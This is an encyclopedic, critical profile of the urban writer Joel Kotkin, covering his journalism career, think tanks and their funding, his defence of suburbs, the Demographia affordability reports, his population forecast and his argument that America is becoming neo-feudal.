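# Joel Kotkin: his career and his views on cities, class and artificial intelligence

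## Career: from California journalist to university fellow

Joel Kotkin is an American journalist and author who writes about cities, population and class. He is a fellow in urban studies at Chapman University, a private university in Orange, California. He is known mainly for defending suburbs against planners who want denser cities, and for arguing that Western countries are sliding into neo-feudalism, his name for a society with concentrated property, little upward mobility and a fixed class order. Since 2023 he has also written that artificial intelligence speeds up this slide. His audience includes newspaper readers, business groups, cities that have hired him as a consultant, and many opponents. Grist's interview *Joel Kotkin the man urbanists love to hate* introduced him as "reviled by smart growth advocates", meaning people who want new building directed into existing urban areas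 at higher density.

### New York, Berkeley and the press

Kotkin grew up in New York and came to California in 1971, as he recalled on the Hoover Institution's podcast *Pacific Century* (2022). He attended the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Kotkin, Joel*, which lists no degree. He moved to Los Angeles in the 1970s, by his account in *Jonathan Gold's Los Angeles* (2018), and made his career there.

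Early in his career, Kotkin seems to have worked at the Washington Post under Ben Bradlee, its executive editor from 1968 to 1991. He told the Hoover Institution podcast that Bradlee probably thought him a savage for having gone to Berkeley and not to Harvard, but he gave no job title or dates. Two later biographies, The Globalist's *Joel Kotkin*, from about 2003, and the Carnegie Council's *Joel Kotkin*, from about 2010, mention the Post only as a paper that carried his articles.

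Kotkin wrote his first book, *California, Inc.* (1982), with Paul Grabowicz. It is an economic history of the state focusing on its new business elite. The two men dedicated it to Carey McWilliams, a left-wing journalist and historian of California. John Chamberlain, a historian of American business, reviewed it in *A Reviewers Notebook* (1982), a column for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education. He noted the pair's "leftist literary connections" and was surprised to find the book "quite a paean to the entrepreneurial spirit".

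Chamberlain was looking for such a paean, but the details he reported support his reading. The book's heroes are builders and financiers: William Mulholland, who brought water to Los Angeles; Amadeo Giannini, whose bank lent to working-class people whom eastern banks would have turned away; and the Stanford engineers who started companies in their garages. Chamberlain also found a contradiction. The authors condemned Ronald Reagan for favouring businessmen as governor, then praised his successor, Jerry Brown, for bringing entrepreneurs in as advisers. They thought Brown might become the spokesman of a rising "new class" of rich and powerful Californians, much the same class that Kotkin later wrote about with alarm.

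(Chamberlain also wrote that Kotkin was born in West Germany. The reference entry has New York, and Kotkin answered "New York" when the podcast's host asked where he was from, so the review is probably wrong.)

Kotkin spent part of the 1980s reporting on Silicon Valley. He remembers that founders then all wanted to build a big company, whereas many today hope to sell to one. He published a novel, *The Valley*, in 1983. In *The Third Century* (1988), he and Yoriko Kishimoto argued that American enterprise and ethnic diversity would keep the economy strong against Asian competition. He also promoted Los Angeles. In a 1989 passage that the libertarian magazine Reason (2014) reprinted, he complained that eastern editors hounded their Los Angeles reporters for "fluff pieces" about entertainment and could not see the city as perhaps the continent's main economic centre.

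For five years he was West Coast editor of Inc., a magazine for owners of growing companies, though his biographies don't give the dates. He moved into television as business trends analyst at KTTV, the Fox station in Los Angeles, and won a Golden Mike Award for business reporting there in 1994. For several years around 2000 he wrote "Grass Roots Business", a monthly column in the Sunday business section of the New York Times. At the same time he was a contributing editor of the Los Angeles Times opinion section and, according to Penguin Random House's *Joel Kotkin*, director of content for Prime Ventures, a venture-capital firm that specialised in new media and technology. He therefore had some experience of the technology industry before he became a critic of it.

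Kotkin's method is to build a large thesis from reporting and history, as two books from this period show. *Tribes* (1993) attributed the economic success of five groups (the British, Chinese, Indians, Japanese and Jews) to strong identity, a passion for knowledge and global networks. Francis Fukuyama found its central claim "bold and suggestive". The sociologist Peter Berger thought it raised valid issues but fell "far short of an adequate discussion" of them. *The New Geography* (2000) argued that digital technology makes location matter more to businesses, because they go where educated workers want to live. A reviewer for Publishers Weekly felt it read like a set of magazine articles. Critics of his later work make similar complaints that his claims go further than his evidence.

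By 1991 Kotkin was also teaching business students at Pepperdine University in Malibu and was already quarrelling with academic planners. Edward Soja, a professor of planning at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), attacked one of his opinion pieces in a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *'The Next Wave'* (1991). Soja called the piece "voodoo journalism" and accused Kotkin of smearing anyone who thought that growth and fairness could go together. He said Kotkin had dismissed the whole UCLA planning school because some of its faculty studied the region's widening income gap. Soja belonged to that school, and this is only his side of the quarrel. The widening gap between California's rich and everyone else later became Kotkin's own main subject.

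### Political self-description

Others usually call Kotkin a conservative, but he does not call himself one. He has described his politics in much the same terms for over a decade. In *Exclusive Interview with Joel Kotkin* (2014), for the California Policy Center, Edward Ring asked him why he was a Democrat. Kotkin answered that he was brought up as one but was now "more or less" politically homeless. He liked the party of Harry Truman and Pat Brown, the governor who built much of California's water and road system. Later that year he published *Time to Bring Back the Truman Democrats* (2014).

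He gave Ring several reasons for not becoming a Republican. He disliked social conservatives. He found libertarians too abstract, saying they "live in a world of theories" and ignore what their ideas do to large numbers of people. He said Republicans were right to oppose California's high-speed rail line but would not fight for ports, roads or water works. He also said that being a Republican in California was "worthless" because the party had no power there.

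On the Hoover Institution podcast in 2022, he went further, calling himself "more of a liberal, not a libertarian at all". He said he considered *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020), his book on the new class order, "more Marxist than conservative". He had studied Marxism under the American socialist Michael Harrington and still thought Marx was a brilliant analyst of capitalism whose remedies were terrible. His articles listed on RealClearMarkets' *Joel Kotkin* page suggest that his views were roughly the same in January 2026. In one article that month, he asked whether social democracy could save capitalism again. In another, five days later, he argued that the answer to high housing costs was wider property ownership, not socialism.

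The conservative label has some basis, though. In the same 2022 conversation, Kotkin opposed racial quotas, an immediate move to net-zero emissions and the view that sex is a matter of identity. He also compared progressive opinion on race, gender and climate to a medieval religion. Much of his work appears in right-wing magazines. But the label fits his economics badly, because he wants public works and thinks the government should have stopped Facebook from buying Instagram and WhatsApp.

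### Fellowships and the Chapman post

From the 1990s on, Kotkin earned part of his living from institutes. He was a senior fellow at Pepperdine's Davenport Institute for Public Policy and at the Milken Institute, and a research fellow in urban studies at the Reason Public Policy Institute. Around 2005 he was an Irvine senior fellow at the New America Foundation, according to Prospect's *Joel Kotkin*, and by about 2010 he had a post at the Legatum Institute in London. These institutes differ politically; Reason is libertarian, for example, and New America is, if anything, left of centre.

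He was also at Chapman University by about 2010 and has been based there since. He is its Roger Hobbs Presidential Fellow in Urban Futures. Chapman's faculty page, *Joel Kotkin*, places him in the School of Communication and also lists a Hobbs professorship in urban studies. In his own June 2026 biography, *About Joel*, he says he is also a senior research fellow at the Civitas Institute of the University of Texas at Austin.

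Kotkin directs the Center for Demographics and Policy at Chapman. Its staff study regional, national and global population trends (ageing, falling birth rates, migration) and look for policies that might improve them. Supervised students do some of the research. Kotkin was lead author of a large housing study there, and in 2026 he was directing another on the future of California's Latinos. He also presents a podcast, *The Feudal Future*, with Marshall Toplansky, who teaches management at Chapman.

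Chapman University's Center for Demographics and Policy lists its donors without amounts, starting with Roger Hobbs. Others include Howard Ahmanson, a philanthropist with a stated interest in land use and eminent domain; Ron Spogli; the land-use lawyer Jennifer Hernandez; and the Southern California Gas Company. Ahmanson and Hernandez also sit on the advisory board, with an engineer from the gas company and an executive of the state's largest independent oil and gas producer. Some of these people and firms have a direct stake in California's building and energy rules, which Kotkin has criticised for years. It is unclear from the list whether the donors influenced the centre's findings or gave because they already agreed with its director, but the list is relevant to readers of the centre's reports.

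### The Houston think tank

Kotkin's other institution grew out of his work for Houston businesses. In October 2014 he wrote *Opportunity Urbanism*, a report for the Greater Houston Partnership, the city's main business group. Wendell Cox, a consultant on housing and transport, and Tory Gattis, a Houston blogger, helped. "Opportunity urbanism" is Kotkin's programme for judging a city by whether ordinary families can afford a home there and move up economically. He uses Houston as the model.

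Five months later, the three launched a think tank. James Brasuell reported the launch in *'Center for Opportunity Urbanism' Think Tank Launched in Houston* (2015), on the planning news site Planetizen. Kotkin was executive director, and Cox and Gattis were senior fellows. The founders presented it as a response to smart growth, to what they called "forced densification" and to hostility toward new suburbs. When Brasuell wrote, its Twitter account had five followers and no tweets.

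In 2019 Charles Blain, who had moved to Texas to work on Greg Abbott's first campaign for governor, launched a group, Urban Reform. The next year it joined with Kotkin's centre to create the Urban Reform Institute, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Charles Blain*. The centre, a charity, remained the legal entity and kept its original name while operating under the new one, according to Intellispect's *Center for Opportunity Urbanism*, a database entry built from the group's tax filings.

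The 2021 filing shows a modest operation that took in $311,000, all from contributions, spent about $323,000 and ended the year with less than $47,000 in assets. Kotkin received $97,500 for a stated 40 hours a week, around 30% of all spending. (Another database, Cause IQ, lists $120,000 for him in *Urban Reform Institute*, possibly for a different year.) Both databases list two grants of $35,000 each, one from the Linbeck Family Charitable Trust and one from the Greater Houston Community Foundation. Leo Linbeck III was vice chairman of the board. The two grants made up less than a quarter of the year's income, and neither database lists the other donors.

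Kotkin probably no longer runs the institute. His June 2026 biography omits it and now lists the Civitas post. The Manhattan Institute's *Joel Kotkin* still calls him the group's executive director, but this is weak evidence because the page seems to combine biographies of different dates. Further down, it says he heads the Center for Opportunity Urbanism, the group's original name. Chapman's faculty page had the old title as late as October 2024. Blain is president of the institute, and Texas Policy Research's *Board of Directors*, as of August 2026, describes him as its "driving force". Most likely, Kotkin stepped back at some point after 2021 and some of his hosts never updated their pages. There is no public date for his departure.

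### Outlets and books

Kotkin is executive editor of New Geography, a website on cities, population and the economy. He was writing for Forbes.com by June 2010, and his weekly "New Geographer" column there was still running in about 2016, according to a biography at Financial Sense. Around 2010 he also had a monthly column in Politico. His work for City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, goes back at least to *Lost Angeles* (2011), and he is now a contributing editor there. He wrote for the Daily Beast from 2014 or earlier until May 2022. He also wrote for a chain of daily newspapers around Los Angeles.

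More recently he has turned towards British and right-leaning outlets. He was writing for UnHerd by around the start of 2022, when the radio host Rod Arquette interviewed him about an essay he had published there (*Kotkin on Arquette Show*, 2022). By June 2026 he had regular columns in Spiked, Canada's National Post and the American Mind, and he was still contributing to the Daily Telegraph that November. He also counts a mainstream American paper, the Los Angeles Times, among his regular outlets.

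His non-fiction books are *California, Inc.* (1982), *The Third Century* (1988), *Tribes* (1993), *The New Geography* (2000), *The City* (2005), *The Next Hundred Million* (2010), *The New Class Conflict* (2014), *The Human City* (2016), *Infinite Suburbia* (2018, as co-editor), *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020) and a later collection on the future of cities, edited with Ryan Streeter.

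## Cities, suburbs and population

In three books, Kotkin developed his case for cities that serve ordinary families. The first was a history of cities (2005), the second a forecast (2010) and the third an attack on fashionable planning (2016).

In *The City* (2005), Kotkin argued that cities last when they are sacred, safe and busy. By "sacred" he meant that residents share a religion or civic faith that holds them together. His earliest example is Mesopotamia, where priests ran the first cities and temples towered over the houses. He used the Roman Empire to show why safety matters. Its towns could trade and grow while the empire kept order, but people left when it no longer could, and Rome itself shrank from about a million inhabitants to some tens of thousands. His examples of busy cities include Phoenician ports such as Tyre, which had little land but grew rich from trade.

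The scheme is hard to test, because a historian can nearly always find that a fallen city had lost one of the three. It does explain why Kotkin worries about rich cities today. He thinks many are becoming places of entertainment for tourists, the wealthy and the childless, with little to keep permanent residents.

### Four hundred million Americans

In *The Next Hundred Million* (2010), Kotkin forecast that the United States would have 400 million people by 2050 and that most of the growth would go to suburbs and smaller cities. He had used the 400 million figure in the Wall Street Journal by October 2006. *WSJ-Kotkin on 400m* (2006), a post on the blog Houston Strategies, reprinted his complaint in the Journal about activists who wanted "to cram people into dense cities and regions".

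Kotkin argued against supporters of smart growth, who hope that denser building will save farmland, shorten car journeys and make public transport viable. In *The Changing Demographics of America*, an extract from the book published in Smithsonian magazine, he argued that suburbs could become greener without becoming dense. He expected smaller houses, more trees, efficient cars and far more working from home, a combination he called "greenurbia". He also thought the country had plenty of room, since only about 3% of its land was urban.

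He also thought critics misjudged suburban life. He cited the economist Jan Brueckner, who found that people in low-density suburbs were 7% more likely than residents of dense urban cores to talk to their neighbours, and 24% more likely to belong to a local club. Jobs also shifted outwards in 95 of 98 leading metropolitan areas between 1998 and 2006.

Kotkin still expected big cities to gain 15 to 20 million people by 2050. But he thought that "superstar cities" such as San Francisco, Boston and Manhattan would serve mainly the elite and those who work for them, while middle-class families would go to "cities of aspiration" such as Phoenix, Houston, Dallas, Atlanta and Charlotte.

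### Families and the Houston model

In *The Human City* (2016), Kotkin argued that planners and developers should judge a city by how well it serves families. He said they instead judge it by its density, its skyline or the talent it attracts. He accepted that dense districts suit many young and single people, but he objected to policies that push everyone else into them.

In his 2010 book, Kotkin listed Japan, Germany, South Korea and Singapore as countries where housing had become dense and expensive and birth rates had fallen. He concluded that preserving suburbs might be critical to keeping American births up. In a report from about 2013, he and several co-authors described "post-familialism", a condition in which family no longer organises most people's lives. They linked it to big, expensive cities, especially in East Asia, where many people stay single or have no children.

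The correlation between density and low fertility is real, but the cause is much less clear. People who want children often move out of city centres before having them, which would lower birth rates there even if density had no effect on anyone's plans. The price of housing also can't be the main explanation in Singapore. Most households there live in flats built by the state, over 90% own their homes, and prices are moderate relative to incomes, yet women have only about one child on average. Cramped flats may still discourage larger families.

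Houston, the model for Kotkin's opportunity urbanism, has no conventional zoning code. Texas also lets developers pay for pipes and roads through special utility districts, which recover the money from new residents, so existing taxpayers don't pay for the expansion. Kotkin claims that cheap land and easy building keep houses affordable, which attracts families, and that workers and employers follow.

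Houston's record fits the claim, but oil also contributed to the city's growth. Kotkin often pointed out that Houston's economy grew more in 2012 than that of any other major American city. But he also called the city an "energy mecca", and oil prices were high that year. Houston's land rules probably helped to keep housing cheap during the boom, but they did not create it.

### The quarrel with Richard Florida

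Kotkin's best-known opponent is Richard Florida, an urban theorist whose *The Rise of the Creative Class* (2002) became a guidebook for mayors. Florida argues that a city prospers if it attracts the creative class, his term for educated and artistic workers, who prefer lively, tolerant places. The economist Edward Glaeser, in *Review of Richard Florida's The Rise of the Creative Class*, summed up the book's thesis by comparing creativity in this century to the ability to push a plough in the eighteenth. A reviewer in The Wilson Quarterly's *Living on the Edge* (2010) described Florida as Kotkin's "some-time nemesis".

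Kotkin and Florida clashed in the Daily Beast in March 2013. In *Richard Florida Concedes the Limits of the Creative Class*, Kotkin cited an article in which Florida had written that "talent clustering provides little in the way of trickle-down benefits". Kotkin took this as an admission that the strategy had failed everyone except the creative class. He mocked Michigan's "cool cities" campaign, which had subsidised the arts in Detroit and elsewhere, and noted that struggling cities such as Cleveland and Toledo had paid Florida for advice. He said growth was going to less fashionable places with oil, farming or factories.

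He also blamed the creative class for driving out families. His example was Bywater, a district of New Orleans where the number of children fell from 968 in 2000 to 285 in 2010. But Hurricane Katrina emptied much of the city in 2005, so the figures are weak evidence about the effects of gentrification.

Florida replied within days. He stood by the finding but called the charge of a concession "hogwash", because he had been writing about inequality in creative cities since 2002. He and the economist Charlotta Mellander had found that workers of every class, including blue-collar and service workers, earn more in bigger and denser cities. But housing there also costs more, and only the creative class comes out ahead after paying for it. Florida blamed a shortage of homes. He wanted denser building, better transit and better-paid service jobs, and he denied that any of this was a reason to expand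 the suburbs.

Kotkin had the stronger argument about living standards, because a waiter whose rent rises faster than his pay has not gained from living near programmers. But he left out the part of the finding that dense, skilled cities seem to raise wages, and he offered no evidence against it. Florida overstated his case when he wrote that everyone who studies the subject, except Kotkin, agrees that density spurs growth. He based this partly on the fact that more urban countries are richer, which doesn't show that density made them richer.

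The two men agreed more than their tone suggests. Both thought that high housing costs were cancelling out the benefits of successful cities, but they disagreed about where to build more homes.

### Preference or scarcity

Kotkin's main evidence that Americans want suburbs is that they keep moving there. In his 2013 article he used counts by Wendell Cox, the housing consultant who later helped him found the Houston think tank. Between 2000 and 2010, the areas within two miles of the centre of the 51 largest metropolitan areas gained 206,000 people, while the ring from two to five miles out lost 272,000. Kotkin put the gain between 10 and 20 miles out at roughly 15 million. The outer suburbs clearly grew more than the centres, but that figure is probably too high for a single ring, since the whole country grew by only about 27 million. It may cover all the outer suburbs.

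The pandemic pushed growth further outwards, and cities then partly recovered. According to Brookings (2026), big cities as a group grew by 1.13% in the year to mid-2024 but by only 0.31% the following year, when 32 of them lost people. Pardue (2026), writing for the Economic Strategy Group, put national growth at 1.0% and 0.5% for the same two years, so big cities grew slightly faster than the country in the first year and more slowly in the second.

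Growth has held up better at the edges of metropolitan areas. *As North Texas' far-flung towns grow, Dallas and its bigger suburbs shrink* (Fechter and Keemahill, 2026) reported that Celina, about an hour north of downtown Dallas, grew by 24.6% in a year, faster than any other American city. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) attributes most of the South's lead in population growth since 2020 to outlying metropolitan counties. *Houston area tops latest U.S. Census growth estimates despite slowing population growth* (Henry, 2026) reported that the Houston metropolitan area ranked first in the Bureau's latest growth estimates.

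A taste for suburbs does not explain all of this. The economist Jed Kolko found in *With Less Immigration, Urban Growth Slowed in 2025* that urban counties grew more slowly that year than suburban, small-city and rural ones, and attributed the general slowdown to falling immigration. Urban counties had otherwise come last this century only during the housing bubble of 2003–2006 and the pandemic years of 2020–2022.

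A deeper problem is that population counts depend on where homes are as well as where people want to live. Suppose a district has 10,000 flats and its zoning forbids any more. Its population can't grow much, however many people want to move in. They bid up rents, and those who are outbid move to the suburbs, where the census counts them as suburban growth. This happens often, because many American cities reserve most of their residential land for detached houses. So high prices in Manhattan and San Francisco are evidence of demand that Kotkin's population counts don't capture.

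High housing prices in dense cities are weaker evidence that people like density itself. Some people pay those prices to be near well-paid jobs and would take a house with a garden if they could find one at the same distance. San Jose consists largely of detached houses, yet its housing is more expensive relative to incomes than housing in New York or San Francisco. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans preferred larger houses further apart, even if shops and schools were several miles away, while 42% preferred smaller homes within walking distance of them.

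Kotkin is therefore probably right about the majority, but 42% is a large minority, and far fewer Americans live in walkable districts. Houston suggests that there is demand for both. After the city cut the minimum lot size inside its inner ring road in 1998, developers built many thousands of townhouses there while the suburbs kept spreading.

### The Demographia reports

Kotkin's case against growth limits relies heavily on an annual survey by Cox, which Kotkin's centre at Chapman publishes with a Canadian think tank. It measures affordability by the median multiple, which is an area's median house price divided by its median household income. Cox calls a market "affordable" at 3.0 or below and "impossibly unaffordable" at 9.0 or above.

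The newest edition, Cox (2026), in *Demographia International Housing Affordability*, covers 96 metropolitan areas in eight countries in the third quarter of 2025. None was affordable. Cleveland was the cheapest at 3.1, and Hong Kong the dearest at 14.1, just ahead of Sydney at 14.0. The American figures show how Kotkin's two groups of cities from 2010 have fared:

| "Cities of aspiration" | Median multiple | "Superstar cities" | Median multiple |
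|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 3.9 | Boston | 6.6 |
| Atlanta | 4.0 | New York | 7.5 |
| Houston | 4.1 | San Francisco | 9.4 |
| Charlotte | 4.9 | Los Angeles | 10.7 |
| Phoenix | 5.1 | | |

The gap between the groups is as wide as Kotkin said it would be, although Phoenix now falls in Cox's "severely unaffordable" band.

Cox attributes high multiples mainly to "urban containment", meaning growth boundaries, green belts and similar limits on building at the edge. A boundary makes the land inside it scarce, which raises land prices and therefore house prices. He notes that all 11 of the impossibly unaffordable markets have such policies. He also notes that national multiples in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand were still at 3.0 or less around 1990. The gap between the most and least expensive American markets grew from 1.7 points in 1969 to 8.2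 by 2025. In his introduction to the report, Kotkin called high prices "largely the product" of limits on peripheral growth. The centre's sponsors for the project include two property developers, who would gain from looser limits.

Economists broadly accept that restricting housing supply raises prices, but a ranking of cities can't establish that limits on building at the urban edge in particular are to blame. In *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply* (2010), Albert Saiz measured how much land around American cities is under water or too steep to build on. He found that places short of usable land tend to have both more expensive housing and stricter regulation. Coastal California has mountains, sea and tight rules, while Houston has flat land and loose rules, so a simple comparison attributes some of the effect of geography to regulation.

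Cox replies that no major American market has run out of land. Even around San Francisco, he says, builders could use large areas of eastern Contra Costa and Alameda counties. This shows that geography is not an absolute barrier, but not how much of the price comes from the rules. Land an hour from the centre is also a poor substitute for land near it.

Differences in demand may also explain why some cities are cheaper than others. In *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth Across U.S. Cities* (2025), Schuyler Louie, John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland found that rising incomes were associated with similar growth in house prices, and in the amount of housing, whether a city's housing supply was tightly or loosely constrained. Other economists dispute their method, and the result concerns growth, so it doesn't explain why some cities were already expensive. But weak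 demand could explain the low prices in Cox's cheapest markets as well as his own account does, since Cleveland, Pittsburgh, Rochester, St. Louis and Detroit all had far larger populations within their city limits in 1950 than they do now. Cox has rejected this kind of explanation, saying in Daily Hive's *Edmonton just achieved its highest-ever housing affordability ranking* that many Canadians blame growing cities and strong demand but that "the international data tell a different story". Dallas and Houston are his best evidence, because they have grown fast and stayed fairly cheap.

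The studies that Cox cites don't single out the edge either. Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko studied zoning in general, including rules against taller or denser building inside cities, and found that it pushes prices well above construction costs. Cox praises New Zealand's new policy of opening land at the edge of its cities. But Auckland's multiple fell from 8.6 in 2019 to 7.7 in 2025, before that policy could have had much effect and after the city had allowed denser housing across most of its suburbs in 2016. Higher interest rates probably also helped to bring prices down. The evidence supports letting people build more both at the edge and in the middle, while Kotkin and Cox put most of their effort into the edge.

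The multiple also leaves out the cost of borrowing, which matters to most buyers. Monthly payments on a 30-year mortgage are more than 50% higher at 7% interest than at 3%, even if the multiple is the same. The multiple is therefore a rough measure of what a family can afford, though it is a fair measure of how prices compare with incomes.

### How the forecast has fared

Kotkin's forecast of 400 million was cautious when he made it. In 2008 the Census Bureau had projected 439 million for 2050. The next year it published several variants, the lowest of which, 399 million, assumed that net immigration would stay just under a million a year (Population Reference Bureau, 2009). In 2012 the Bureau cut its main projection to 399.8 million, almost exactly Kotkin's number. The U.S. Census Bureau's *What a Difference Four Years Make* (2012) attributes the cut of 39.2 million to 24.4 million fewer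 migrants, 17.8 million fewer births and a slightly smaller starting population, slightly offset by fewer deaths.

Official projections have since fallen well below his. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Projected to Begin Declining in Second Half of Century* (2023) projects a peak of nearly 370 million in 2080. Sandra Johnson's slides, *2023 National Population Projections* (2024), give 364.3 million for 2060, and only 397 million in a scenario with 50% more immigration. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects 364 million in 2056 and a decline after that, even though its count is broader and includes US territories and some Americans abroad. On these figures, the population in 2050 will be at least 35 million below Kotkin's forecast.

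Lower births account for most of the gap between Kotkin's population forecast and current projections. When he wrote, the fertility rate had just reached 2.1 children per woman, about enough for a population to replace itself, and he expected a "baby boomlet" to follow. The rate peaked in 2007 and had fallen to 1.60 by 2024. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to fall to 1.53 by 2036, and expects deaths to outnumber births from 2030. It assumes that immigration will average 1.2 million people a year from 2037 to 2056, which is higher than the long-run assumption behind the old figure of 399 million. Lower immigration therefore can't explain the fall in projections from 400 million to 364 million, though it explains much of the fall from 439 million to 400 million.

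Low immigration could still push the total lower. The budget office estimates that net immigration was 410,000 in 2025, and its projection depends on a recovery. Pardue reports that the Census Bureau expects 321,000 in 2026.

Kotkin was more accurate about how the United States would compare with other countries. He said its population would keep growing while those of its main rivals shrank, and the populations of China, Japan and Russia are all falling. China's decline began in 2022, more than a decade before he thought it might.

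The fall in American births is harder to reconcile with his belief that suburbs protect fertility. It happened while the suburbs were still growing, and the Congressional Budget Office attributes it mainly to a decline among women under 25, few of whom would have been buying a house. Expensive housing may have led some older couples to delay or forgo children, but preserving suburbs was not enough to keep the birth rate up.

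## Class: the argument that feudalism is returning

Kotkin defends suburbs partly because he thinks a republic needs a large class of people who own a farm, a shop or a house. In his view, owners depend less on the rich and on the state. For more than a decade he has argued that this class is declining in the United States and that a fixed hierarchy is replacing it.

### From the Gilded Age to the Middle Ages

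In 2013, Kotkin warned that California was splitting into oligarchs, clerisy, yeomanry and serfs, according to National Review's *The New Feudalism*. His *The New Class Conflict* (2014) extended the argument to the whole country. It argued that two classes were rising at the expense of the yeomanry, the small-business owners and homeowners whom Kotkin sees as heirs to Thomas Jefferson's small farmers. One was the tech oligarchs, who own and run the largest technology companies. The other was the clerisy, the academics, media workers and officials who shape opinion.

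The 2014 book compares this order mainly to the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of Carnegie and Vanderbilt. But Kotkin's *In the Future We'll All Be Renters*, an extract, already uses the word "neo-Feudalism" and warns of "a vast, non-property owning lower class".

In Kotkin's *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020), the medieval comparison takes over. He borrows the three estates of old France. The clerisy replaces the clergy, the First Estate, and the oligarchs replace the nobility, the Second. Everyone else belongs to the Third Estate, which he divides into the yeomanry and the new serfs, who own little and have little prospect of owning more. (He is not always consistent. In a passage that Econlib, an economics website, quotes from the book, he calls the whole Third Estate the yeomanry.)

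The new comparison to feudalism commits Kotkin to a stronger claim than a comparison to the Gilded Age would. The Gilded Age had enormous fortunes, but Americans restrained them, as Kotkin said on the Hoover Institution podcast. In a feudal order, people inherit their place and share a creed that justifies it. So he needs evidence that the rich have got richer and that Americans can no longer rise above the class they were born into.

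### How the order is supposed to form

In *America's Drift toward Feudalism* (American Affairs, 2019), Kotkin argued that the return of feudalism begins with digital markets, which he thinks tend towards "natural monopolies". A social network, for example, becomes more useful as more people join it, so a firm that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. It can then squeeze suppliers and shut out rivals. Kotkin wrote that Google, Facebook and Microsoft control 80 to 90% of their key markets, and he compared the founders to the barbarian warriors who seized territory after Rome fell.

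Kotkin argues that a few owners are growing very rich while everyone else finds property harder to acquire. He blames this mainly on house prices, and says large investors outbid families for houses and then rent them out. He also blames regulation. In the 2014 book he cited a government report that put the yearly cost of federal rules at over $10,000 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 workers, compared with roughly $7,500 in bigger firms.

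Education used to offer another way up, but Kotkin thinks it now mostly passes status down. Elite universities have become more expensive and matter more to a career. Graduates also marry each other: the share of men with degrees who married women with degrees rose from 25% in 1960 to 48% in 2005. (Part of that rise needs no theory of class, because far more women had degrees by 2005.)

Kotkin argues that the clerisy makes this order look legitimate. He says its members claim to speak for science and expertise, and punish dissent in universities, newsrooms and film studios. The oligarchs need such allies and increasingly employ them, as Jeff Bezos did when he bought the Washington Post. People at the bottom come to depend on state benefits, with no realistic way to move up.

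Parts of this are plausible, but Kotkin is careless with numbers. In the 2019 essay, he says that fewer than a hundred billionaires own as much as 50% of the world's assets. He seems to have garbled a comparison by the charity Oxfam, which found that a few dozen billionaires owned as much as the poorest half of humanity, who own very little. All the world's billionaires held roughly 3% of household wealth at the time. He also reports that the hundred largest private landowners in America increased their holdings by nearly half between 2007 and 2017, to over 40 million acres, but that is still less than 2% of the country's land.

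The clerisy is the hardest class to define. Kotkin cites the writer Michael Lind's estimate that it makes up 15% of the workforce, and the political scientist Charles Murray's estimate of about 2.4 million people, roughly a tenth as many. The larger group, which includes schoolteachers and salaried doctors, probably doesn't share an outlook and an interest, though the smaller one might.

The alliance between clerisy and oligarchs has also weakened. In *Our Neo-Feudal Future*, a First Things essay from the pandemic years, Kotkin wrote that today's nobility was united in its progressive outlook. But Mark Zuckerberg, Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk all attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Kotkin had predicted that some of the very rich would reconsider the alliance if an expanding welfare state threatened their wealth. The companies' owners changed sides quickly, which suggests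 that self-interest held the two groups together more than shared beliefs did.

### Is the middle class falling?

Kotkin's main statistic for the decline of the yeomanry is the share of American adults in middle-income households, which fell from 61% in 1971 to 51% in 2019. In the First Things essay he treats this as a slide towards serfdom and says that working people used to move into ownership, but that the flow now "runs in the opposite direction".

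Most of the net movement out of the middle was upwards. The Pew Research Center (2024), which produces the figures, found that the middle-income share of Americans was still 51% in 2023. Since 1971 the upper-income share had grown from 11% to 19%, and the lower-income share from 27% to 30%. These figures compare the population at two dates and don't follow individuals, so they can't show how many people rose or fell. Immigration and ageing also changed who was in each group.

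*The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper Middle Class* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes the idea that the middle has been "hollowed out". Pew's measure of the middle is also a problem, because its lower cutoff rises with the national median income. Pew counts a household as middle-income if it has between two-thirds and twice that median, so a family can be better off than its counterpart in 1971 and still count as lower-income.

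This makes the figure much weaker evidence of a slide into serfdom, but Kotkin can still make a more modest argument. Middle-income families have to bid for houses against a larger group of richer ones, and their share of income has shrunk. By his figures, the middle 60% of households received 53% of total income in 1970 and barely 45% in 2012.

Home ownership is a better test, because Kotkin defines the yeomanry by what it owns. He gives the national rate as 44% in 1940 and 63% in 1970. In 2014 he reported that it had fallen from a peak of nearly 70% to 65%, and thought it might fall further. It fell to about 63% in 2016 but was back at about 65% by 2025. On this measure, the yeomanry is about as large as it was in the period he misses.

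The young have done worse. In his 2019 essay, Kotkin says that homeownership among people aged 25 to 34 fell from 45.4% in 2000 to 37% in 2016. Census Bureau figures for householders under 35, a slightly different group, also reached their low in 2016, at about 34%. By 2025 they had recovered only to about 37%, compared with 43% in 2004. The Census figures overstate homeownership among the young because they leave out those who still live with their parents.

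Inheritance may be Kotkin's best argument that feudalism is returning. If young people can buy a house only with help from parents who own one, then property passes down by birth, which is closer to feudalism than anything in the Pew figures. He reports that over 60% of Americans aged 18 to 22 expect inheritance to be their main source of wealth as they age. This figure measures only what they expect, and many of them will probably be disappointed.

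Kotkin's evidence on mobility is mixed. He cites the Equality of Opportunity Project, a research group led by the economist Raj Chetty, which found that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 grew up to earn more than their parents, but only 50% of those born in the 1980s did. Later in the same essay he says that three-quarters of American adults will not be better off than their parents, which is hard to reconcile with the 50% figure. The fall is serious, but Chetty and his colleagues also found that a child's chance of climbing from the bottom fifth of incomes to the top fifth, already low, had barely changed for people born since the early 1970s. Americans gained less from growth than their parents had, but the ranking of families became no more rigid. Another figure supports Kotkin's argument better. The chance that a middle-class earner will reach the top of the earnings ladder has fallen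 by about 20% since the early 1980s.

His pandemic warnings now look too pessimistic. In the First Things essay, he cited estimates that a third or more of small businesses might close permanently. Many did close, but Americans filed about 5.5 million applications to start businesses in 2023, up from 3.5 million in 2019. Most of those businesses will never employ anyone, so the increase only partly addresses his worry about small employers.

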